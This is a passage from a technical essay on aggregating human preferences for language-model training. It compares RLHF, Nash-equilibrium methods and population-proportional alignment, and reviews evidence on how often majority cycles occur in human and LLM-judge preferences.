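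The entropy version is simple, but it relies more on the reward model. RLHF without a penalty only needs the scores to be in the right order, whereas preference matching also needs the differences between them to be right. Doubling every score would change the 60/40 policy to 69/31.

Ignoring the reference model also removes the protection against nonsense. The entropy term rewards the policy for spreading over all 10^470 or so texts of 100 fragments, including gibberish. If all the gibberish had the same score, a good answer would have to score more than 1,082 points higher to be more likely than all of it combined. No set of human comparisons could establish such a lead, because much smaller leads already imply near-unanimous choices. A practical version therefore has to restrict the policy to plausible answers.

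Duplicate answers also distort this policy. If we add a copy of B to the 60/40 example, the copy has the same score as B, so the policy gives A 43% of the time and B or its copy 57% of the time. The minority's answer becomes the more common one, although nobody has changed their mind. The equilibrium would still give only A.

### Why no payoff in the preference game can match the target

Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff makes the preference-matching policy the equilibrium of the preference game, if the payoff uses only information that a developer can learn. Raw shares and log-odds, for example, both give only the Condorcet winner, which always exists in a Bradley–Terry population without ties.

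Their theorem concerns a target policy π\* that gives all n answers positive probability. The game's payoff for answer i against answer j must satisfy two conditions:

- When both players give the same answer, the payoff is a constant C.
- When they give different answers, the payoff is f(π\*(i)/π\*(j)) for some smooth function f.

Neither C nor f may depend on the target or on n. The restriction to ratios matches the data people's choices provide, since under the Bradley–Terry model the share who prefer i to j determines the ratio π\*(i)/π\*(j). Finding π\*(i) itself would require summing exp(r(y)) over every possible text, and n is also unknown and enormous.

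The target must also be the only policy that solves the game for the player being trained. Without this requirement, a constant payoff would qualify, because it makes every policy a solution. The theorem is that no payoff meeting these conditions works for every target.

The proof begins with a consequence of uniqueness. If the target is the only solution and gives every answer some probability, it must earn the same payoff against every answer the opponent might give. Against answer j it earns

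C × π\*(j) + the sum of π\*(i) × f(π\*(i)/π\*(j)) over all other answers i

For every possible target, this total must be the same for every j. Shi and colleagues therefore move a small amount of probability from one answer to another and compare how the totals change for two opposing answers whose probabilities stay fixed. This argument uses at least five answers. The two totals can stay equal only if f(x) + x × f′(x) is the same for every x, so f must have the form a/x + b for constants a and b.

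Putting this form back into the total gives

b + (C + (n − 1) × a − b) × π\*(j)

This is equal for every j only if the bracket is zero, so b = C + (n − 1) × a. But a, b and C cannot depend on n, so a must be zero and b must equal C. The payoff is then the same for every pair of answers, so every policy is a solution and the target isn't unique.

### What the theorem leaves possible

The equation for b also shows how to escape the result. If the payoff may depend on n, we can set a = −1, b = 0 and C = n − 1, which is one of the examples that Shi and colleagues give. For the 60/40 target, the payoffs to the player being trained are:

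| | Opponent gives A | Opponent gives B |
|---|---|---|
| Player gives A | 1 | −2/3 |
| Player gives B | −3/2 | 1 |

Giving A 60% of the time earns zero against either answer, and any other mix loses to one of them. As in matching pennies, the player gains by giving the same answer as the opponent, so the game is no longer a contest over which answer people prefer. It also has little practical use, since a developer with a complete list of the answers and their scores could calculate the target directly.

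Shi and colleagues leave open whether a payoff that is continuous but not smooth could work. They also leave penalties for future study. The theorem rules out exact matching by a smooth payoff alone, but adding a penalty, such as an entropy term, can make it possible. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds, the payoff is the log-odds, and each player also receives the entropy of its own policy. A player's objective is then its average score plus its entropy, minus the same quantity for the opponent. The preference-matching policy is therefore best whatever the opponent does.

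With two answers, the penalised equilibrium can nearly match each answer's share of supporters when the contest is close, but the match gets worse as the majority grows. With τ = 0.25 and equal reference probabilities, it gives answer A 59.9% of the time when 60% of people prefer A, 69% when 70% do, and 83% when 90% do.

All of this assumes that a preference-matching policy exists, but Shi and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to define one for populations that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit. One can still apply the entropy method to the fitted scores, but for the 45/30/25 population the resulting policy repeats the errors of the fit, including the reversed majority between A and C.

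### Answers in proportion to supporters

Kim and colleagues start from a similar example and object that RLHF and NLHF both switch completely if a slight majority tips the other way. They want the policy to follow the sizes of the groups instead, where a group is everyone who ranks the same answer first.

The simplest way to do this is the rule, mentioned earlier, that gives a randomly chosen person's favourite answer. Voting theorists call it random dictatorship. In the 45/30/25 population, it gives A 45% of the time, B 30% and C 25%. Kim and colleagues use it as a benchmark and ask for a rule that satisfies four axioms:

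- Monotonicity: if someone moves an answer up their ranking, its probability does not fall.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets at least as much probability.
- Population-proportional alignment: each answer's probability is at least α times the share of people who rank it first, where α is greater than zero but may depend on the population.
- Population-bounded manipulability: by misreporting its preferences, a group with population share w cannot raise its favourite's probability above γ₁ × w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1.

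An α of 1 means exact proportionality, and an α of 0.5 means every group gets at least half of its share. Under the manipulation axiom, only a group that includes the whole population can make its favourite the only answer.

Random dictatorship satisfies all four axioms. Unpenalised RLHF satisfies only monotonicity and Pareto efficiency, and the unpenalised equilibrium satisfies only Pareto efficiency. The equilibrium fails monotonicity in a cycle of three, where A's probability is the margin of B over C divided by the sum of all three margins. A larger majority for A over B increases that sum and so lowers A's probability. With the margins of the 45/30/25 population, increasing that majority from 70% to 75% would lower A's probability from 50% to about 45%.

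### What pairwise shares reveal about unlabelled groups

Random dictatorship requires knowing each person's first choice, but preference data usually record only the winner of each comparison. Kim and colleagues use an example with two populations and three answers to show that pairwise shares do not always determine the groups' sizes.

| Population | Rankings |
|---|---|
| First | One third y₁ over y₂ over y₃; one third y₂ over y₁ over y₃; one third y₃ over y₁ over y₂ |
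| Second | Two thirds y₁ over y₂ over y₃; one third y₃ over y₂ over y₁ |

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₁ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃. Random dictatorship gives each answer a third of the time in the first population, but in the second it gives y₁ two thirds of the time, y₃ one third and y₂ never. No method that uses only the pairwise shares can match random dictatorship in both populations, because the shares are the same and the method must therefore give the same result.

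Pairwise shares do set upper limits, however. People who rank an answer first prefer it to every rival, so the group can't be larger than the answer's lowest share against any rival. Kim and colleagues write this limit as

u(y) = the smallest value of P(y ≻ y′) over all rivals y′

In the 45/30/25 population, A's shares are 70% against B and 45% against C, so u(A) is 45%. Similarly, u(B) is 30% and u(C) is 25%. Both these limits and the groups' sizes add up to 100%, so each group must be exactly as large as its limit. In this case, the pairwise shares are enough to work out what share of people ranks each answer first.

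In the two populations above, the limits are two thirds, one third and one third, which add up to four thirds and so are consistent with different group sizes. Kim and colleagues' algorithm gives each answer with probability proportional to its limit, so it gives y₁ half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Every group in either population then gets at least three quarters of its share. But in the second population, y₂ appears a quarter of the time even though nobody ranks it first.

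The three-quarters figure is one case of a general guarantee. No group is larger than its limit, so every group gets at least a fraction of its share equal to 1 divided by the sum of the limits. A developer can calculate this fraction from the pairwise shares without knowing who belongs to which group.

The guarantee can be weak when there are many answers. Suppose there are M answers, every contest is an exact tie, and half of the population ranks y₁ first while the other half ranks it last. Because the pairwise shares are all equal, the algorithm gives y₁ with probability 1/M, although half of the population ranks it first. With 20 answers, this is 5%, a tenth of the group's 50% share. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using only pairwise shares can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in all populations.

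Such a population is a worst case. Kim and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people whose rankings were noisy versions of a common ranking of 20 answers. On average, the largest group contained about a quarter of the people, and the algorithm guaranteed every group about 34% of its share.

### How the methods differ on the earlier examples

The algorithm uses each answer's worst contest, the Borda rule uses its average result, and the equilibrium depends on all the contests together. The examples in earlier sections show these differences.

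| Population | RLHF without a penalty | Equilibrium | Population-proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer A to B | A | A | 60% A, 40% B |
| Five labellers and three colours | Red | Blue | 60% blue, 40% red |
| 45/30/25 | A | 50% A, 10% B, 40% C | 45% A, 30% B, 25% C |

In the colour example, two labellers rank red first and three rank blue first, so the algorithm again matches the proportions of first choices exactly. It never gives green, because every labeller prefers red to green.

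Only the population-proportional policy gives the minority's answer in the first two examples. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can be both population-proportional and Condorcet consistent. If 60% of people prefer A to B, Condorcet consistency requires a policy that never gives B, which leaves B's supporters with no share.

Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter β that trades one aim for the other. The probability of each answer becomes proportional to u(y) × exp(β × u(y)). With β = 0, this is the original algorithm. With β = 10, the 60/40 policy becomes about 92/8. As β grows without bound, the policy gives only the answer with the highest limit. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is that answer, because its lowest share is above one half and every other answer's is below. In a cycle, the policy still gives only one answer, which for the 45/30/25 population is A, even though A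 loses to C. With a very large β, the policy therefore loses both proportionality and the equilibrium's guarantee.

### Misreporting

Kim and colleagues also show how a group can exploit RLHF. Suppose 30% of people rank y₁ over y₂ over y₃, 45% rank y₂ over y₁ over y₃, and 25% rank y₃ over y₁ over y₂. Unpenalised RLHF gives y₁, which has the highest Borda score. If the 45% group pretends to rank y₁ last, RLHF always gives y₂, the favourite of that minority.

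The equilibrium can be even more vulnerable to false reports. In another of their examples, three groups favour y₁, y₂ and y₃ respectively, and the members of each group split evenly over the other two answers. The first group is one percentage point larger than a third of the population, the second is one point smaller, and the third is exactly a third. y₁ is then a narrow Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium gives only y₁. If everyone in the third group claims to prefer y₂ to y₁, the three contests form a cycle, and the probability of y₃, that group's favourite, rises from zero to 94%.

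Under the population-proportional algorithm, the same lie raises the probability of y₃ from 33% to 37%. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with population share w cannot raise its favourite's probability above (w + 1)/2, which is two thirds for a group of this size. A more exact formula, which also uses the favourite's limit, gives about 43% here. The algorithm is less vulnerable because lies about a rival answer cannot lower its limit below its supporters' share of the population.

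### Experiments with films and language models

Kim and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons and computed a policy for recommending films. They measured its win rate against a film chosen at random, and its proportionality as the α of the worst-served group.

| Method | Win rate | Lowest fraction of its share that any group got |
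|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| Population-proportional, β = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |

RLHF and NLHF scored zero for proportionality because each left out at least one film that someone ranked first. The proportional policy gave every group at least about half its share, but its win rate was nearly 18 points lower. Increasing β eventually raised its win rate to RLHF's but reduced its proportionality to zero. When one group misreported its preferences, the probability of its favourite rose by an average of 6.1 points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF and 0.09 under the proportional method with β = 1.

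This is good evidence that the algorithm works when every film is on the list and comparisons are plentiful. A language model has to learn the limits from sparse data, which is harder because each limit depends on an answer's worst contest. Kim and colleagues train a "selector" that picks the rival that does best against a given answer. They then train the policy towards the probabilities implied by the estimated limits, with KL penalties in both stages.

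They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters. In one test, the model answered questions such as "What is your favorite color?" with one of ten colours, and 1,000 simulated people supplied the preferences. With β = 0, its answers beat those of the original model 62% of the time, and the worst-served group got 9% of its share. With β = 1, the figures were 84% and 0.03%. DPO reached 86% and gave the worst-served group essentially none of its share.

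The trade-off went in the expected direction, but 9% is far from proportional. Kim and colleagues generated the rankings the same way in their simulation of 20 answers, where the exact algorithm guaranteed every group about 34% of its share. Training evidently lost much of the proportionality guaranteed in theory.

For a more realistic test, they used the 52,000 prompts of the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset and invented two groups, making up 80% and 20% of the population. In one version, one group wanted answers that an elementary school pupil could understand and the other wanted answers for PhD students. In the other version, one group wanted friendly answers and the other wanted unfriendly ones. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers for each group and later classified the trained model's answers.

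| Groups | Method | Win rate against the original model | Lowest fraction of its share that either group got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | β = 0 | 76.1% | 0.14 |
| Expertise | DPO | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Style | β = 0 | 84.0% | 0.50 |
| Style | DPO | 84.8% | 0.38 |

The method made almost no difference to proportionality in the expertise test. It improved proportionality more in the style test, while lowering the win rate by less than one point. Kim and colleagues attribute the weak effects largely to noise in GPT-4.1's classifications and describe the results as initial evidence. They didn't compare the method with NLHF in these tests because they considered NLHF unsuitable for training on a fixed dataset.

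### Three axioms for a distribution over answers

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to bring together preference matching and group proportions. They argue that classical voting theory produces a ranking or a winner, whereas a language model must assign a probability to each answer. They propose three axioms for choosing these probabilities.

Preference matching requires the policy to reproduce every pairwise share whenever some policy can, which is exactly when the population fits the Bradley–Terry model. If 60% prefer A to B, for example, the policy must produce A and B in the ratio 60 to 40. The axiom places no constraint on the policy for the 45/30/25 population, because no policy reproduces all three of its pairwise shares.

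Preference equivalence requires answers in symmetrical positions to have equal probability. In a cycle of three equal groups, renaming y₁ as y₂, y₂ as y₃ and y₃ as y₁ leaves the population's rankings unchanged, so each answer should get one third. The published definition is too loose because it allows one to swap two answers and then undo the swap by renaming them, which would make any two answers equivalent in any population. The example still makes the intended condition clear, and a unique equilibrium also satisfies it.

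Group preference matching is the most demanding of the three. It divides the population into subgroups that each fit the Bradley–Terry model, finds the preference-matching policy for each subgroup, and averages these policies in proportion to the subgroups' sizes. If we divide the 45/30/25 population by ranking, each subgroup's policy always gives that subgroup's favourite answer, so the average is 45% A, 30% B and 25% C.

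Xiao and colleagues prove that RLHF satisfies preference matching and preference equivalence but not group preference matching. They use "RLHF" to mean fitting a reward model and giving each answer y a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). Preference-matching RLHF does this, as does ordinary RLHF with τ = 1 and a uniform reference model. The result doesn't mean that RLHF with a smaller penalty preserves a minority's share.

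They also claim that group preference matching always determines a single policy, however one divides the population. This seems to be wrong under their definition. Suppose that half the population ranks y₁ over y₂ over y₃ and the other half ranks y₃ over y₂ over y₁. If we treat everyone as one group, the answers tie on every pair, so the Bradley–Terry model fits with equal scores and the policy gives each answer probability one third. If we treat the two halves as separate groups, the policy gives y₁ and y₃ probability one half each and never gives y₂.

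The two views also conflict in this example. Preference matching requires a probability of one third for each answer, while proportionality to first choices requires one half, zero and one half, so no policy can satisfy both. The views agree when there are only two answers, as in the 60/40 example, but with three answers a developer may have to choose between them.

Xiao and colleagues suggest a practical approximation based on first choices. A developer would estimate the target p\* from the fraction of people who rank each answer first, then fit the reward model as if the share who prefer y to y′ were p\*(y)/(p\*(y) + p\*(y′)). The fitted scores reproduce the target exactly, so a reward model can represent a proportional mix even for a population with a cycle. But the method needs information about first choices, which ordinary pairwise records don't always contain.

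### Errors, rejected answers and compromises

Whether a 60/40 policy is fair depends on why people disagree. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard methods treat conflicting choices as noisy observations of a common truth, although the conflicts may reflect different values. If A is correct and 40% of labellers made a mistake, a policy that answers in the same proportions repeats the mistake 40% of the time. Always giving the majority's answer is better for such a question.

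The shares alone don't show which explanation is right. If 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B, there is a minority to represent. But the shares would be the same if every person chose A 60% of the time because the two answers seemed almost equally good. Nobody would then firmly prefer B, so giving B as the answer 40% of the time would serve no particular group.

Proportionality can also give weight to an answer that most people reject. Suppose 45% of people rank A over B over X, 45% rank B over A over X, and 10% rank X over A over B. The equilibrium gives only A. The population-proportional algorithm gives A 50% of the time, B 41% and X 9%, although 90% of people rank X last. This may be acceptable if X is a poem in an unusual style, but not if X is abusive. Kim and colleagues can reply that increasing β to 10 reduces X to about 0.2% while B keeps 23%. But the same setting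 would remove a small group's harmless favourite just as effectively, because the effect of β depends on how many people prefer an answer, not on why they prefer it.

Compromise answers have the opposite problem. Suppose 45% of people rank A over B over C, 45% rank C over B over A, and 10% rank B over A over C. B beats both other answers by 55 to 45, and nobody ranks it last, but random dictatorship gives B only 10% of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of proportionality depends only on people's first choices. Their algorithm gives B 38% of the time here, but only because the pairwise shares aren't enough to determine how few people rank B first.

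The algorithm also handles duplicates poorly. If we add a second copy of C to the 45/30/25 population and people choose between the copies at random, each copy has a limit of 25%. The algorithm then gives A 36% of the time, B 24%, and the two copies of C 40% between them, although only a quarter of the population favours C. Random dictatorship would divide C's 25% between the copies. The results differ because the algorithm cannot distinguish copies that share one group of supporters from copies that have separate groups.

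A developer could solve part of this problem by asking people to pick their favourite answer from a list, or by recording which comparisons came from the same person. Either would help distinguish populations with identical pairwise shares. But "the share of people who favour an answer" would have no definite meaning until the developer decided which answers to put on the list and whether two wordings count as one answer.

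## How often no answer is majority-preferred

Without a penalty, NLHF gives several answers to a prompt only if no answer is a Condorcet winner, so its value to people who disagree depends on how often that happens. Liu and colleagues argue that there is almost never a Condorcet winner when there are many possible answers. Their theorems concern small panels of labellers who each rank a very large number of answers, and the results can be quite different for a large population.

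### Random rankings from a small panel

Suppose that each of m labellers ranks the same n answers. In the simplest model, which voting theorists call "impartial culture", each labeller independently picks a ranking, and all rankings are equally likely. The more general Luce model gives each answer i a positive weight λᵢ. A labeller builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each answer from those that remain with probability proportional to its weight. If A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1, for example, a labeller ranks A over B over C with probability 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. With equal weights, the Luce model reduces to impartial culture.

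Liu and colleagues assume that all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits. They prove that with three or more labellers, the majorities contain at least one cycle with probability at least

1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂ × n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. No reward model can then match every majority, but this doesn't settle what the equilibrium does, because there can be a Condorcet winner above the cycle. Liu and colleagues therefore also prove that the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as

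n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up, and "roughly" means ignoring powers of log n. The exponent is −1/2 for three labellers, −2/3 for five and −1 for any even number. For three labellers who rank at random, the probability works out at about 2.78/√n − 2/n:

| Number of answers | Chance of a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 94% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 8.6% |
| 10,000 | 2.8% |

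Mark Garman and Morton Kamien conjectured in 1968 that this probability tends to zero under impartial culture. Robert May proved it in 1971, and Lisa Sauermann found the exact rate for odd panels in 2022. Liu and colleagues extend this work mainly by allowing unequal weights.

### Why a winner becomes rare

An answer y fails to be a Condorcet winner if at least half of the m labellers, or l = ⌈m/2⌉, rank the same rival above it. Suppose each labeller ranks a fraction u of the n answers above y. Any given group of l labellers then unanimously ranks about n × uˡ rivals above y. For y to win, this number must be below about one, so u must be below about n^(−1/l). One labeller ranks y that high with probability about n^(−1/l), and all m labellers do so with probability about n^(−m/l). Any of the n answers could be the winner, so we multiply by n to find that a Condorcet winner exists with probability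 about n^(1 − m/l).

With three labellers and 100 answers, for example, some answer is majority-preferred 26% of the time. A rough estimate counts only answers that rank in about the top ten on all three lists. Each answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, which gives about a 10% chance that at least one does. This estimate is too low because a low rank on one list can be offset by high ranks on the other two.

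To turn this into a proof, Liu and colleagues have each labeller draw a random finishing time for each answer i from an exponential distribution with rate λᵢ, then rank the answers from fastest to slowest. This gives exactly the same distribution of rankings as the Luce model. Once y's finishing times are fixed, its rivals' results against it are independent of each other, which makes the probabilities much easier to bound. Unequal weights change the probability of an early finish by only a limited factor, so they don't change the exponent.

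The proved upper bound is so loose that, for three labellers and equal weights, it exceeds 100% unless there are more than about 10^30 answers. Liu and colleagues' simulations are more informative about realistic numbers. They covered three to six labellers and 100 to 400 answers, with a million simulated panels for each setting and one answer given up to 1.65 times the weight of each of the others. The chance that this favoured answer was a Condorcet winner fell at the predicted rate.

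With an even number of labellers, an answer can tie with another, and an answer that is tied but unbeaten is enough for a single-answer equilibrium. By the same reasoning as above, the chance that some answer is unbeaten with four labellers falls only as n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1) for a Condorcet winner. Mixed policies still become the norm as n grows, but much more slowly than you would expect from the theorem's exponent.

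### When some labellers agree

Liu and colleagues extend the result to panels in which some labellers have arbitrary rankings, as long as more than ⌈m/2⌉ labellers follow the Luce model. In a panel of 101, up to 49 can have any rankings, including identical ones. The bound on the chance of a Condorcet winner then falls as n^(−1/51), where n is the number of answers, so halving the bound requires about 2 × 10^15 times as many answers.

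The probability of a Condorcet winner eventually tends to zero, as the theorem states, but it can stay close to one for any number of answers that a developer could compare. Suppose 49 labellers share one ranking and the other 52 rank at random. The 49 labellers' favourite loses to a given rival only if at least 51 of the other 52 prefer the rival, which has a probability of about one in 10^14. Even with a million rivals, the favourite is almost certain to be a Condorcet winner, so a united minority of just under half decides the outcome.

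### Three answers

Cycles are much less common when there are few answers. For three answers, Liu and colleagues randomly drew the share of people holding each of the six possible rankings, with every combination of shares equally likely. About 6% of the draws produced a cycle. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives the exact value under this assumption as 1/16, or 6.25%, for a very large electorate. If each person instead picks a ranking independently at random, the chance of a cycle is 5.6% for three people and approaches 8.8% as the group grows.

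These figures depend on which distribution of rankings is treated as random, and none of them describes real opinions, but they show how much the number of answers matters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labellers usually rank only a few responses. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine. If three labellers ranked at random, there would be no Condorcet winner 11% of the time with four answers and 30% of the time with nine.

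### From a panel to a population

The Luce model gives a very different result if we ask the whole population. A labeller settles the order of answers i and j when first choosing one of them, and at that point i's chance relative to j's is always λᵢ to λⱼ, whatever other answers remain. So

P(i ≻ j) = λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores r = log λ. A population that follows the Luce model therefore has no majority cycles, and one score per answer is enough to give its pairwise preferences exactly. An answer with a strictly higher weight than all others is the Condorcet winner. The cycles in Liu and colleagues' theorems arise because a few labellers are an unreliable sample of this population.

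For a fixed number of answers with distinct weights, a large enough panel reproduces all the population's majorities. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, tells us how large is enough. If the top answer has a margin of at least d over every rival, the chance that it fails to be the Condorcet winner in a panel of m labellers is at most

(n − 1) × exp(−2 × m × d²)

In the simulated population where one answer has 1.65 times the weight of each of the others, about 62% of people prefer that answer to any given rival, so d is about 0.12. With 300 answers, it is the Condorcet winner in only about 0.2% of panels of three. By the bound, 344 labellers would make it the winner at least 99% of the time. Because the panel has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of answers, 615 labellers would be enough for a million answers.

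The requirement becomes much harder to meet when several answers are almost equally popular. If 100 answers have weights spaced evenly from 1 to 2, the top answer beats the second by only 50.13% to 49.87%, and the bound requires nearly three million labellers. If all the weights are equal, every contest in the population is a tie, and a panel of any size picks winners by chance. With 1,000 labellers, the margins would typically be between one and two points. An equilibrium computed from such majorities may contain several answers, but only because the population supports them almost equally.

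A preference model pools choices from many people to estimate the population's shares, so the large-panel result is more relevant to NLHF than the small-panel theorems. The Luce model also leaves out groups of people with different rankings, which are the usual source of lasting cycles. The 45/30/25 population has such groups, and its cycle would remain however many people we asked. How often real populations have no Condorcet winner therefore depends on how their opinions are divided, which we can't learn from a theorem about the number of answers.

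### Opinions along one line

Some divided populations, such as those with single-peaked preferences, always have a Condorcet winner. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) credits the idea of single-peaked preferences to the economist Duncan Black. Preferences are single-peaked when the answers can be placed along a line and each person likes an answer less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. People may have different favourites, but the order of the answers must be the same for everyone.

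Black showed that the median answer then wins. To find it, we add up the shares of people who rank each answer first, going from left to right along the line, and stop at the answer that takes the total past one half. The people whose favourite is this answer or one to its left are a majority, and they all prefer this answer to any on its right. By the same argument from the other end, it beats every answer on its left.

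NLHF can give a single answer even when people strongly disagree. For example, five answers to a political question might range from strongly against a proposal to strongly in favour, with 40%, 8%, 4%, 8% and 40% of people ranking them first. This population is highly polarised, but at least 52% prefer the middle answer to each of the others. The equilibrium therefore gives only the middle answer, although just 4% of people rank it first.

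When preferences over three answers are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle answer on the line last. In the 45/30/25 population, every answer is some group's last choice, so no ordering of the answers makes the preferences single-peaked. Answers to a typical prompt may also differ in length, tone and political slant at once, and then there is usually no single line that everyone accepts. Black's argument applies best to prompts where people disagree about one thing.

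### Elections and polls

Elections offer the largest collections of complete rankings. *BallotRank* (2026) examined 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and found that all but two had a Condorcet winner. It also examined 22,309 polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website where anyone can set up a ranked vote. Only 73.6% of these polls had a Condorcet winner.

The difference between the two is expected from the effect of panel size. The online polls with a winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots, whereas a public election usually has thousands of voters and few candidates. Political candidates may also be easier to place along a line than the options in an online poll. A small group choosing among many options resembles the setting of Liu and colleagues' theorems, but roughly three quarters of the online polls still had a winner.

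Some polls lack a Condorcet winner because of ties, which are common in small electorates, rather than a cycle at the top. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates these cases in a varied collection that also treats sports results, such as Formula 1 races, as ballots. In 86% of the elections, one option beat every other. In another 8%, some option was unbeaten but tied with at least one rival. About 6% had no unbeaten option, so every equilibrium must be a mix. Rankings of cities lacked an unbeaten option much more often. Among these, 37% had an outright winner and 28% had an unbeaten option with ties, which leaves about 35% with neither.

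When an outright winner existed, every voting rule in that study chose it at least 88% of the time overall. The Borda rule did worst on Formula 1 results, where it chose the winner 77% of the time. So in most of these elections, ideal RLHF and the equilibrium would have given the same single answer.

These rates are hard to apply to language models. Voters choose among a handful of candidates, whereas a model could give an enormous number of answers, many of them poor. We need to know whether the best answers to a prompt form a cycle, and we cannot learn that from election data.

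### Cycles from noise and from automated judges

Preference data can contain cycles even if the population's preferences have none. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 69% prefer A to C, which is what a Bradley–Terry model would predict from the first two figures. If a different person labels each pair, the three labels form a cycle about 22% of the time. With 101 people labelling each pair, the majorities form a cycle less than 0.1% of the time. Counting cycles in data with one label per pair therefore gives almost no information about how often a population has no majority-preferred answer.

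Paraphrases add to this problem. Halpern and colleagues note that people's choices between paraphrases may reflect only minor idiosyncrasies, so the votes are nearly tied and a small sample can easily show the wrong majority. If three answers had exactly equal support and different people labelled each pair, the recorded majorities would form a cycle 25% of the time, regardless of the number of labellers, as long as no pair tied.

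Developers also use language models as judges because human labels are expensive. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such judges' preferences are inconsistent. Three models answered the same instructions, and a judge compared each pair of answers twice in each order. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the three preferences were inconsistent for 4.0% of instructions when the models clearly differed in quality and for 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% in every test, close to the 25% that coin tosses would give.

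These inconsistencies come from one judge, so they are not evidence that people disagree. Xu and colleagues attribute them partly to position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. They found no majority cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all instructions and both orders, but some cycles appeared when they used a single judgement with the answers in random order. Averaging over instructions can hide cycles that matter to NLHF, though, because the equilibrium depends on the answers to each prompt.

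Repeating the comparisons helps distinguish random errors from a consistent contradiction, but one has to check consistency both within and between runs. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) give two extreme cases in *Can LLMs Rank?*. A judge that picks a new random ranking in each run never contradicts itself within a run, although its rankings are worthless. Another judge that reports the same cycle every time is perfectly stable between runs but contradicts itself within each one. In tests on housing allocation and emergency-room triage, Llama was the most consistent within a run, while Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

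If a preference model learns from a judge that always reports the same cycle, NLHF can produce a mixed policy even for a prompt on which everyone agrees. More judgements from the same judge would not remove this error. Comparing the judge's cycles with human choices would show whether the cycles reflect disagreement among people, but several people would have to compare the same answers.

### People's comparisons of AI outputs

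The claim that people's preferences over model outputs are often cyclic rests on few direct counts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, cite work in psychology and voting theory for the claim and test their model of cyclic preferences on synthetic data. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built test sets of 216 to 363 cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. To make a cycle, it switched the quality that decided the preference from one pair to the next, so A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness. Such data can test whether a preference model can represent cycles, but they can't be used to estimate how often people's majority preferences would form one.

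*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looked for cyclic preferences in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. It dropped ties and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. It split the log-odds for these pairs into a part that differences between model scores can explain and a cyclic part. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by weighted squares, compared with an average of 2.5% in data simulated from a Bradley–Terry model. Only 0.8% of the simulations gave a share as high as the one in the Arena votes.

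The result is good evidence that the Bradley–Terry model does not fit these votes exactly, although the misfit is small. The loop part can be positive even when every majority agrees with a single ranking, because the sizes of the majorities may still break the Bradley–Terry rule, so the result is not a count of majority cycles. No individual loop of three models stood out from chance, and counting ties as half a win for each model weakened the result to a probability of 6%. The test also assumes a logistic link between scores and choices, so scores with a different link could in principle fit the votes better.

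Pooling votes across prompts can produce a cycle even when every prompt has a Condorcet winner. Suppose voters agree on every prompt, but they rank the models' answers A, B, C on a third of prompts, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. In the pooled votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Pooling can also cancel out cycles that run in opposite directions on different prompts. The Arena result therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often a prompt has no majority-preferred answer.

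*TASTE* (2026) comes closer to a direct measurement. Designers compared AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria, and the study checked 80 cases per criterion for majority cycles. Random rankings would have produced a cycle in 21.1% of cases. The observed rate was at or below this level for all nine criteria, and significantly below it for four. The results therefore give no sign that disagreement between groups of designers made cycles more common than they would be by chance.

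*TASTE* interprets the low rates as evidence that the designers shared a weak common ranking, with individual variation, rather than belonging to rival factions. But rival factions can also produce low rates. If 60% of people had one ranking and 40% had exactly the opposite, the larger group would win every contest, so there would be no cycle. Opinions polarised along one line don't produce cycles either. Low cycle rates are evidence against the kind of disagreement that NLHF turns into a mix, but they don't rule out deep divisions.

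Measuring this for language models would require many people to compare the same answers to the same prompt, with some repeated comparisons to estimate each person's consistency. It would also require enough prompts to distinguish factual questions from matters of taste or politics. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, which has some of these features. The dataset contains rankings by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who ranked answers by their own preferences, including answers to prompts that the researchers had chosen in advance. Few published studies count majority cycles in people's rankings of text answers, and the available results don't support a general estimate of how often a prompt has no Condorcet winner.

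## What the mix does for people who disagree

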